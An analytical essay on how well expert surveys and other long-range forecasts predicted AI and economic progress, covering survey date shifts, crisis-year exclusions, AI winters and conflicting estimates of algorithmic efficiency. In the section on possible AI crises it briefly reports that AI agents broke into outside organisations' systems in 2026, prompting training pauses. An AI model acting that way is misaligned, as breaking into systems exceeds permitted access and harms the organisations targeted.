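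By a strict count of what machines can do in 2026, 12 of the tasks in the 2022 survey were achieved earlier than forecast, two are overdue (Angry Birds and StarCraft) and 18 are not yet due. Eleven of those 18 are due in 2027, including laundry, LEGO, telephone banking and translation. If machines still can't do any of the eleven by then, 12 tasks will have been early and 13 late, and the survey will look balanced rather than far too cautious. The forecasts for tasks that machines could already do when respondents answered are harder to excuse, because no later result can improve them.

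### Fixed dates and fixed distances

Suppose respondents know nothing about a task except that it sounds moderately hard, and always answer "seven years". The table shows their errors for two possible arrival dates. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.

| When asked | Forecast | Error if it arrives in 2023 | Error if it arrives in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2023 | 0 | +6 years |
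| 2022 | 2029 | −6 years | 0 |

Suppose respondents to two surveys, taken in different years, both say that AI will be able to do a task in six or seven years. If AI first does the task in 2023, the earlier forecast may look very accurate and the later one badly wrong, even though both groups knew equally little. Alexander suspects that something like this happened. Respondents may say "six or seven years" in any year to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away.

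To test this, he compared the 50% dates from 2016 and 2022 for each of the 32 tasks. The dates would be unchanged if respondents had stuck to their original forecasts, and six years later if they had kept predicting the same number of years to wait. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two. The mean shift was only about one year later, because three tasks moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam by 24 and a best-selling novel by 14.

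Few tasks actually moved by about three years. Grouping Alexander's figures by the date given in 2016 shows three quite different patterns.

| 50% date given in 2016 | Tasks | Median movement by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 13 | 5 years later |
| 2026 | 15 | 1 year later |
| After 2026 | 4 | 19 years earlier |

For the tasks that seemed closest, respondents pushed their dates back so that the predicted wait stayed nearly the same from one survey to the next. Some of this was justified, because Angry Birds and StarCraft had been forecast for 2020 and neither had clearly been achieved by 2022. But respondents also moved their early date for poker eight years later, although a machine had already won.

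A preference for round numbers may explain why the forecast dates for the 15 tasks in the middle row changed so little. In 2016 the median wait for all 15 was exactly ten years. In 2022 it was exactly five years for eight of them, which moved their date from 2026 to 2027. Across the whole 2022 survey, 22 of the 32 median waits were exactly five or ten years. Respondents may have thought carefully and concluded that the eight tasks were now half as far away, or they may have just picked five as a round number instead of ten.

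Small samples could also produce part of the pattern. So few people answered each question in 2016 that some tasks got unusually early or late dates by chance, and a new sample would tend to give less extreme ones. This affects the four distant tasks most. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 respondents had already given much earlier dates for three of them, but that doesn't rule out chance, because the comparison uses the same 2016 answers. The 2019 results do suggest that most of the change for novels happened before 2020, since respondents said 2034 in that survey and 2032 in the 2022 one.

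### The date for HLMI

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 survey, and in December 2024. The 2024 results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's account of them gives the new forecasts and the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from all four surveys, but it doesn't assess how accurate the old forecasts were. The earlier surveys' dates for the automation of every occupation come from a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance…*, which cites the 2023 survey paper.

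| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Wait | 50% date for automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

(Published figures differ slightly. Sarma and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey.)

The HLMI date barely moved from 2016 to 2022, even though GPT-3 and the first capable image generators appeared in those years. It then moved 12 years earlier in fourteen months, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen. If respondents had kept predicting HLMI 45 years ahead, their 2024 date would have been 2069. Instead, the predicted wait more than halved, which also contradicts Platt's Law.

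The shifts between surveys are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats HLMI and the automation of all occupations as one event, and summarises the 2023 answers as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends quoting that range instead of a single median year.

### Why the dates moved

Changes in wording can't explain the differences in most of these comparisons. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The only exceptions are comparisons with the 2019 survey, in which a different team used a different definition of HLMI and a stricter standard for tasks.

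A change in who answered is harder to rule out. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 participants, nearly four times as many as in 2022. Some groups of researchers also consistently expect faster progress than others. In both 2016 and 2019, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave earlier HLMI dates than those with first degrees from North America, though the 2019 difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If the share of such respondents rises, the median moves earlier even if nobody changes their mind.

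The extra venues can't explain the whole shift, because the 2024 survey also used six venues and its HLMI date was another five years earlier. But the response rate also kept falling, from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and finally 10%. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the 2023 survey. This would move the date only if the kind of person who ignores the survey changed from one year to the next. That is possible, since ChatGPT may have made people who expect rapid progress keener to answer.

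One known gap in the sample probably makes the surveyed date later. The researchers who ran the 2024 survey think it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. Portfolio notes that the heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the median expert does. If their staff agree with them, under-representing those staff can't be the reason the date moved earlier.

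The largest drop in the forecast date for HLMI came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which strongly suggests that the news influenced respondents. If they had kept giving the same number of years, the date would have moved one year later, but it moved 12 years earlier. It is less clear whether respondents worked out what the new systems implied. After ChatGPT, 24 years may have sounded as moderate as 45 once had, and a change of mood would produce the same medians as careful reasoning.

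The forecasts for automating every occupation give some reason to suspect that mood affects respondents' answers. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved 26 years later, while the date for HLMI, which is nearly the same thing, moved two years earlier. It is hard to think of news that would justify both changes. In *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether respondents really expect machines that do everything better than people to sit largely unused for generations. He suspects they are choosing not to think about it too hard. But the gap between the two dates narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, so the answers have become less inconsistent.

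If news caused the changes in forecasts, dates for the tasks it affected most should have moved differently from the rest. Between 2016 and 2022, progress was fastest in language, and the median forecast moved two years later for language tasks and six years later for games. Respondents may have been learning from that progress, but in 2016 they had also given most of the games earlier dates, and early dates moved later whatever the subject. Comparing tasks with the same date could help separate the two explanations, but only six language tasks and two games were dated 2026, which is too few.

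In AI Impacts' series of surveys, the HLMI date has also moved earlier every time. Forecasters who use all the available information should revise in both directions, because they should already have made any revision they can predict. A long run of earlier dates would therefore mean that researchers react too slowly. Three revisions are too few to show this, since three coin tosses come up all heads or all tails a quarter of the time.

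Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, and more of them than the 49 in 2019, to tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel that could do this. In spring 2026 its median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028. If the same people answer that question again in 2027, their answers will show who still gives the same year and who has moved it one year later, leaving the wait unchanged.

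## Leaving crisis years out of the comparison

A researcher can separate optimism about ordinary years from failure to foresee a crisis by leaving out the crisis years and recalculating the error. If the forecasts are still too high, the crisis can't fully explain the error. The clearest test of this kind comes from economics.

### Ten-year growth forecasts in Japan

In February 2006 and February 2007, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sent a questionnaire to about 3,000 members of the country's main association of economists and about 100 professional forecasters at private institutes, and received 608 responses. Respondents forecast average annual growth over the next ten years, assuming no huge outside shocks or changes of policy. *Uncertainty in Long-Term Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Morikawa, 2019) compared their forecasts with actual growth.

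Respondents were supposed to ignore shocks like the global financial crisis. Morikawa, who had designed the questionnaire, therefore calculated each error both for all ten years and without fiscal years 2008 and 2009.

| Average annual change | Mean forecast | Mean error, all ten years | Mean error without 2008 and 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP after inflation (real) | 1.71% | +1.32 points | +0.49 points |
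| GDP before inflation (nominal) | 2.36% | +2.31 points | +1.30 points |
| Total factor productivity | 1.23% | +0.51 points | +0.48 points |
| Consumer prices | 0.91% | +0.59 points | +0.43 points |

Without the two crisis years, the median error was 0.58 percentage points for real growth and 1.40 for nominal growth. Leaving those years out removes more than half of the error in real growth, but the forecasts are still clearly too high. Real growth averaged about 1.2% a year in the other eight years, and the mean forecast was about 40% above that.

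Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, is the closest of the four quantities to technological progress. Its forecast error hardly changes when the crisis years are left out. One possible explanation is that the crisis cut spending without making Japanese firms' methods any worse. Another is that official productivity estimates are often smoothed, which would hide a two-year dip.

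Specialists in macroeconomics or economic growth overestimated real growth by about 0.2 percentage points more than other respondents. Members of the economists' association overestimated it by about 0.25 points less than the private forecasters. The government did worse than either group. In a column on the same study, Morikawa notes that a 2006 government strategy forecast 2.2% growth a year, which was 0.9 points too high even without the crisis years. Ordinary people may forecast growth better than any of these groups. In *Mid-term Economic Growth Forecasts for the General Public*, Morikawa found that the public's five-year forecasts were much more accurate than those of the government, private economists and firms.

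The 608 responses amount to little more than one test of one country's economists, because the two ten-year periods share nine years and the 2007 questionnaire showed respondents the mean and median answers from 2006. Morikawa warns against generalising from the results.

### Did forecasters extend the recent past?

Morikawa suggests that respondents may have extrapolated past growth. Respondents were given the after-inflation growth rates in the questionnaire, which were 1.1% a year over the previous ten years and 2.2% over the previous twenty. Their mean forecast of 1.71% is close to the midpoint.

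Respondents who extended only the latest ten years would have forecast 1.1%, slightly below what Japan achieved outside the crisis. Extrapolation can therefore explain the optimism only if respondents gave weight to the longer period, which included the boom of the late 1980s. It doesn't explain their inflation forecasts. Prices had fallen by 0.1% a year over ten years and risen by less than 1% a year over twenty, but the mean forecast was higher than either figure. Respondents seem to have made a different mistake, expecting Japan to return to normal. Morikawa also suggests that the government's policies may have been worse than respondents expected.

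If forecasters do extrapolate, they should be too optimistic after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, economists forecast average US productivity growth over the current year and the next nine. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares these forecasts with actual growth. From 1992 to 1998 the forecast was 1.5% a year, and productivity then grew by 2.1% to 2.7%. By 2004, after several years of fast growth, forecasters had raised their forecast to 2.5%, but productivity grew by only 1.3% a year over the following decade.

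Kishor concludes that forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss turning points, but the 1990s forecasts fit this less well than the later ones. In February 1997, official figures put productivity growth over the previous ten years at 0.7%, so a forecast of 1.5% was about twice what simple extrapolation would have given. The official figures were also misleading, since statisticians first estimated growth in 1996 at 0.8% and eventually revised it to 2.7%. Forecasters who seem to have missed a boom may have had no way of knowing it had begun.

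Leaving the financial crisis out of the decade after 2004 would probably make the 2004 forecast look worse. Although 2009 was a terrible year for the economy, American productivity rose quickly because firms cut working hours faster than output.

Other growth forecasts also show errors that outlast a crisis. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, by Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, finds that long-range forecasts for 38 countries tend to rise after sustained strong growth. Forecasts of world growth made a decade earlier were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, though those years were mostly a crisis and its aftermath. The San Francisco Fed's *Wringing the Overoptimism from FOMC Growth Forecasts* (2020) applies Morikawa's check to much shorter forecasts by Federal Reserve officials. Their first forecasts for 2008 to 2016 were too high by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, or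 1.3 without 2008 and 2009. Their forecasts for 2017 to 2019 were too low, after the officials had lowered their estimates of the economy's normal growth rate.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also made their forecasts after good years. Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% in the first half. The median career was only six years long. If progress had then slowed, extrapolating from good years, as the American economists did in 2004, would have made the researchers' forecasts too optimistic. But spending on AI kept rising, and an extrapolation from a period of growth can be too low if growth speeds up.

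### Energy costs fell faster than experts expected

Energy experts have erred in the opposite direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, some from experts and some from models that extend past trends, with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre linked to the study. It also reports that the median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, which means they underestimated progress.

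The models also underestimated progress, but their medians were closer than the experts' to actual costs for five of the six technologies, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. So these experts would have been more accurate if they had extrapolated more. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

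Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies, together with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. Forecasters could call this a favourable shock and ask to exclude it, just as economists exclude a financial crisis. This is partly possible for wind power. A 2015 survey asked wind experts to ignore outside influences such as interest rates and steel prices, which both later fell. Adjusting for those falls closes only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual costs. The effect of policy is harder to remove because policy affected the whole period.

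The six technologies are related, and the researchers warn that their results come from one particular period. But the comparison matters for AI, because AI between 2016 and 2026 resembled solar power more than it resembled Japan's economy. Investment in both AI and solar power grew faster than most people had expected.

### What AI forecasters assumed about disruption

Morikawa could fairly leave out 2008 and 2009 because his respondents were supposed to assume that nothing like the financial crisis would happen. But removing crisis years is unfair to forecasters who took the risk of a crisis into account. Suppose one economist had ignored the instruction, allowed for a possible crisis and forecast growth of 0.4% a year. That forecast would have been almost exactly right over the full ten years, but would look 0.8 points too pessimistic without the crisis years.

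*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a more general form of this problem. In its simulation of 10,000 outcomes, one forecaster made the best possible forecast each time and a second added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the second forecaster's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, it was smaller (1.61 against 2.12). Removing the lowest outcomes is a milder version of the same mistake, because it also favours people whose forecasts are too high.

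*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what forecasters predicted instead of by what happened. For example, the 2016 survey's tasks can be grouped by the ten-year probability that forecasters gave them. Researchers can use this method without deciding which years were crises, but it can't show whether a crisis caused the misses.

Whether it is fair to leave out a crisis when scoring forecasts from AI Impacts' surveys depends on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents forecast HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so anyone scoring those forecasts should leave out a serious disruption to science. The questions about the automation of every occupation have no such condition, and neither, it seems, do the questions about individual tasks, which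 define "feasible" but don't mention disruption. A respondent who thought a funding collapse was likely should have given lower probabilities for those tasks, and leaving the collapse out would penalise them for anticipating it.

The survey's researchers suggest that this difference may help explain why respondents expect the automation of every occupation so much later than HLMI. Disruption is unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap between the 50% dates in the 2023 survey. For lost time alone to account for the gap, respondents would have to expect science to stand still for 69 of the 93 years before the later date. They might instead fear that science could collapse permanently, which would push the 50% date back a long way. But that fear should hardly affect the 10% dates, which were much sooner and still differed by ten years (2027 against 2037).

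### A chess champion after 28 ordinary years

Simon and Newell's 1957 chess forecast was off by 30 years. How much of that error came from AI winters depends on how long the winters delayed progress. People often date the first winter from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993, a total of 12 years.

| Lost years removed | Ordinary years until Deep Blue's win | Error of the ten-year forecast |
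|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | +30 years |
| 6 | 34 | +24 years |
| 12 | 28 | +18 years |
| 30 | 10 | 0 |

With all 12 years removed, the forecast is still 18 years too early. AI winters would explain the whole error only if three-quarters of the period had been lost to them.

Removing all 12 years is also too generous, because it assumes that computer chess made no progress during the winters. Chess 4.5 won a state championship in Minnesota in 1977, and Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. Chess programs improved largely because computers became faster, which continued while other AI research lost its funding. If chess progressed at half its normal speed during the winters, they delayed it by only six years and the error is 24 years, while if it progressed at full speed, the error is still 30 years.

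Crisis years should usually explain less of the error in a forecast date for AI than in a growth forecast. If progress stops for a year, the arrival date moves by one year, so removing 12 years can't reduce the error by more than 12 years. A growth rate has no such limit because an economy can shrink. Japan's must have shrunk by about 3% a year in the two years that Morikawa removed, which is why they accounted for more than half of the error despite being only a fifth of the decade. AI rarely goes backwards in this way because laboratories that lose staff and money still keep most of their methods and results.

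### When over-promising causes the crisis

AI researchers' forecasts may have helped to cause the AI winters, whereas Japanese economists' forecasts didn't cause the financial crisis. In 1966 a committee chaired by the Bell Labs sceptic John Pierce reported that machine translation had achieved little, and the US government sharply cut funding for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact researchers had promised, and the government stopped supporting AI at most universities. The researchers who warned in 1984 of an AI winter described a similar sequence, in which disappointment spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders.

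If optimistic forecasts lead to disappointment, and disappointment leads to cuts, then the optimism partly caused the delay. Removing those years would excuse forecasters for a delay they had helped to cause. It would also leave out the years that show an upward bias most clearly.

AI winters had other causes too. In the early 1970s, DARPA moved its money towards research with direct military uses, in fields well beyond AI. In the late 1980s, cheap general-purpose computers destroyed the market for the specialised machines that many AI companies sold. Nobody has a reliable way to divide the lost time between these causes and over-promising. Someone who blames over-promising for half of it should remove six of the 12 years from the chess example, which leaves an error of 24 years. (A financial crisis isn't always an outside shock either. The San Francisco Fed cites an official American inquiry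 that found plenty of warning signs before 2008, including an unsustainable rise in house prices.)

### Busts without booms

Removing slump years but keeping boom years makes forecasts look less optimistic than they were. Suppose that over ten years a field makes one unit of progress in each of six ordinary years, none in two slump years and two in each of two boom years. The average is one unit a year, so a forecast of one unit a year is right. Without the slump years, the average rises to 1.25, and the same forecast looks too pessimistic. Removing the boom years as well brings the average back to 1.

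The condition AI Impacts attaches to its HLMI question has this asymmetry because it rules out only "negative" disruption. A sudden increase in investment may surprise forecasters as much as a collapse does, but respondents were not told to ignore it.

Morikawa's check is lopsided in the same way. He removed the two crisis years but kept fiscal 2010, when Japan's economy grew by about 3% as it recovered. Leaving out that year as well would raise the remaining error in real growth from about 0.5 points to about 0.7. Leaving out fiscal 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami disrupted production, would lower it. Researchers who choose which years to leave out after seeing the outcomes can shift the result a good deal without doing anything obviously unreasonable.

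The chess example also includes a boom, from 1980 to 1987, when companies and governments spent heavily on AI. If each of those seven years brought two years' worth of progress in chess, the 40 years contained 35 ordinary years' worth of progress, even with the 12 winter years left out. The error would then be 25 years instead of 18.

Leaving out only the bad years can only raise average progress, and so can only reduce the measured optimism. If the forecasts still look too optimistic, as they did in Japan, progress must have fallen short of them in ordinary years too. If they now look too pessimistic, the method may be the cause.

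### Did AI have a crisis between 2016 and 2026?

The pandemic is the most obvious crisis to leave out. Morikawa (2024) found that it was an extremely large shock to economists' forecasts in Japan, but it was probably a much smaller one for AI. Universities and offices closed in 2020, and a shortage of chips followed, but OpenAI released GPT-3 that summer and DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes before the end of the year. Robotics may have lost more time than other fields, because testing a robot from home is harder than training a language model there.

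In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, which made it harder for Chinese laboratories to train large models. But a task counts as feasible if even one leading laboratory could do it, and American laboratories could still buy the chips. The controls would therefore have delayed a task only if a Chinese laboratory would otherwise have been the first able to do it.

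OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training between July and September 2026, after their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The ten-year forecasts had already come due, so the pauses did not affect which tasks were feasible by the deadline. A long pause could still affect the evidence, because demonstrations up to June 2027 count, and some feasible tasks may go undemonstrated if laboratories build less before then.

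None of these events was a funding collapse, and AI investment grew enormously over the decade. The field as a whole probably lost no more than a year.

A lost year means AI had only nine ordinary years to develop, so the outcomes should be compared with what experts expected after nine years. In the fixed-probabilities wording, the expected count rises by roughly two tasks a year in the second half of the decade. In the fixed-years wording, spreading the 12.9 expected successes evenly over the decade gives about 1.3 a year. The table uses these rates and the strict count of 12 tasks.

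| Years lost | Error, fixed years | Error, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | +6.4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | +4.4 |
| 2 | −1.7 | +2.3 |
| 3 | −3.0 | +0.3 |

With the fixed-years wording, removing one year would change the result from +0.9 to −0.4, but chance alone could produce a much larger change. With the fixed-probabilities wording, removing three years would not quite eliminate the optimism, and nothing between 2016 and 2026 plausibly delayed AI by that long. On the generous count of 30 tasks, the forecasts were already too cautious, and each year removed makes them look more cautious.

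Removing the effect of the investment boom would do the opposite. If spending produced 12 ordinary years of progress in ten, the outcomes should be compared with what experts expected after 12 years. In the fixed-years wording, the strict-count error would then rise from +0.9 to about +3.5. The disputed tasks matter more than the choice of which years to remove, because each year of adjustment changes the error by one or two tasks, and 18 tasks are still in dispute.

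## Measuring what drives AI progress

The claim that the investment boom packed 12 ordinary years of progress into ten was an assumption. Measuring this instead requires knowing how much each driver grew and how much progress it produced. Outsiders can roughly measure several drivers, but they can't observe algorithms directly, and their estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enormously.

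### What outsiders can observe

A language model's training compute is easy to estimate if its developer publishes the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Developers often don't publish these numbers, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the compute estimates for models released since 2024 uncertain.

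Even an exact figure for the final training run would leave out most of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024, and the rest on experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released product. A figure for the final run also leaves out the compute behind any larger model whose outputs the new model learned from, a method known as distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. Someone who counts only that 3% will attribute a more than thirtyfold reduction in compute to better methods.

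The 2016 questionnaire stated that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, or by a factor of about 1.35 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If hardware prices kept falling at the earlier rate, cheaper chips explain only a small part of that growth, and developers must have roughly tripled their spending on each training run every year or kept the chips running for longer.

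Outsiders can estimate what some companies spend on research computing from their filings, but Cunningham and colleagues found no series showing how spending changed over time. A series in dollars would also need adjusting for price changes, and no standard price index fits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

Counts of researchers have a similar weakness. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but they include all employees, not just researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring research effort as an average of the growth in researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants, weighted by laboratories' spending on each. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on staff, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on compute, which grows 3.3-fold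 a year (the rate for the world's stock of AI chips). Its research effort then grows about threefold a year. Nobody can yet calculate this for real laboratories, because nobody publishes how much compute is used to run AI research assistants.

A token count is a poor measure of how useful text is for training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small language models from scratch, pairing public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 one drew on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering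 may matter less for large models, and that much of the value of new designs comes from making large training runs possible.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a remainder

If new methods reach the same capability with a third of the compute, each unit of compute counts as three:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute.

To calculate algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually measure how capable a new model is, estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it, and divide by the compute the new model used. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output left after accounting for labour and capital. In both cases, the remainder includes every error in the measured quantities.

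The invented figures below cover two years of progress.

| Case | Growth in effective compute | Growth in training compute | Algorithmic efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 144-fold | 16-fold | 3x |
| Training compute grew less than outsiders thought | 144-fold | 4-fold | 6x |
| Developers had tuned the model to the tests | 36-fold | 16-fold | 1.5x |

The algorithms are the same in every row, but a fourfold error in one model's training compute is enough to double the estimated rate of progress, and correcting inflated test scores can halve it. The remainder also includes improvements in data quality, which is why Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress".

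### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known estimate is that algorithms for language models become about 3x more efficient each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a similar halving time of 9 months for image recognition, though the interval ran from under 4 months to more than 25.

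The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. The estimate is biased if laboratories with better methods use more compute than the others, or less. Anson Ho, who was joint first author of the paper and wrote the Epoch AI post, accepts that growth might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated, and calls the objection potentially devastating.

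The estimate of about 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's LLaMA family, because those models share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

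Because *k* is a divisor in an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. Separate calculations for each LLaMA generation give central estimates of 4x, 5x and 20x, with confidence intervals that together run from 1x to 50x. The researchers distrusted the highest estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls after one developer has reached it. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he tracked the smallest amount of compute that had achieved each score. That amount fell by a median of 16x a year, and by an average of 57x when he applied his own subjective weights, which he rounds to 60x. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. One critic attributed the high estimate to two models that had used unusually large amounts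 of compute, but removing them lowered the weighted average only to 44x and left the median at 16x.

Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. A catch-up rate of 16x a year is therefore compatible with a rate of 3x or 6x at the frontier, which measures how much further the best developers could go with the compute they have. Catch-up estimates also become absurd when they are annualized from short periods. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 244-million-fold improvement (5^12) a year.

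Similar numbers can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure is for the compute needed to train a model. The 7½-month figure is for the cost of running open models after removing the effect of falling hardware prices, so it is also a remainder, but from a different calculation. The agreement between these two figures is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

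| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models with public designs and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, extrapolated from small experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score of the leading models | 6x (1x to 50x) |
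| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10x (2x to 50x) |
| Scher | Matching a score already reached, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x |

Experiments with public methods can also underestimate progress at the frontier by missing improvements that companies keep secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may have data and algorithms that never spread to the rest of the industry.

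### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that an improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is wrong for the most important improvements. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings would give a factor of 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

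Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers compared designs at different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gap grows to several hundredfold. Together with a better balance between model size and data, which also helps large models most, and a handful of smaller improvements, the switch to Transformers accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold.

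The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. By this estimate, much of the progress that seems to come from steadily finding new ideas came from using a few old ones with more and more compute.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI says the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. It also notes that AI kept improving in the year before its February 2026 post without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

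If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, even when the measurement is perfect. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that use only part of their network for each token. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient each year, because its advantage grows with size. But it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

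There is also no longer a single way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms, because the gain from each can depend on which improves first. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Suppose both start at 10, so capability is 100. Raising *A* alone to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to exploit it. Raising *T* to 1,000 first brings capability to 10,000, and raising *A* to 1,000 afterwards multiplies that by 100, to a million.

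### A thousandfold difference after ten years

Algorithmic efficiency grows about 59,000-fold in ten years at 3x a year and about 60 million-fold at 6x, roughly a thousand times as much. The difference in time is smaller. If training compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, the effective compute reached in ten years at 6x takes nearly 13 years to reach at 3x.

Even that overstates the disagreement if a forecaster takes both the efficiency estimate and the value of extra compute from the same study. The table applies the 2025 formula to each LLaMA generation, first with training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and then with it held constant.

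| Models used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Yearly gain in capability, compute growing | Yearly gain, compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 0.54 | 0.26 |
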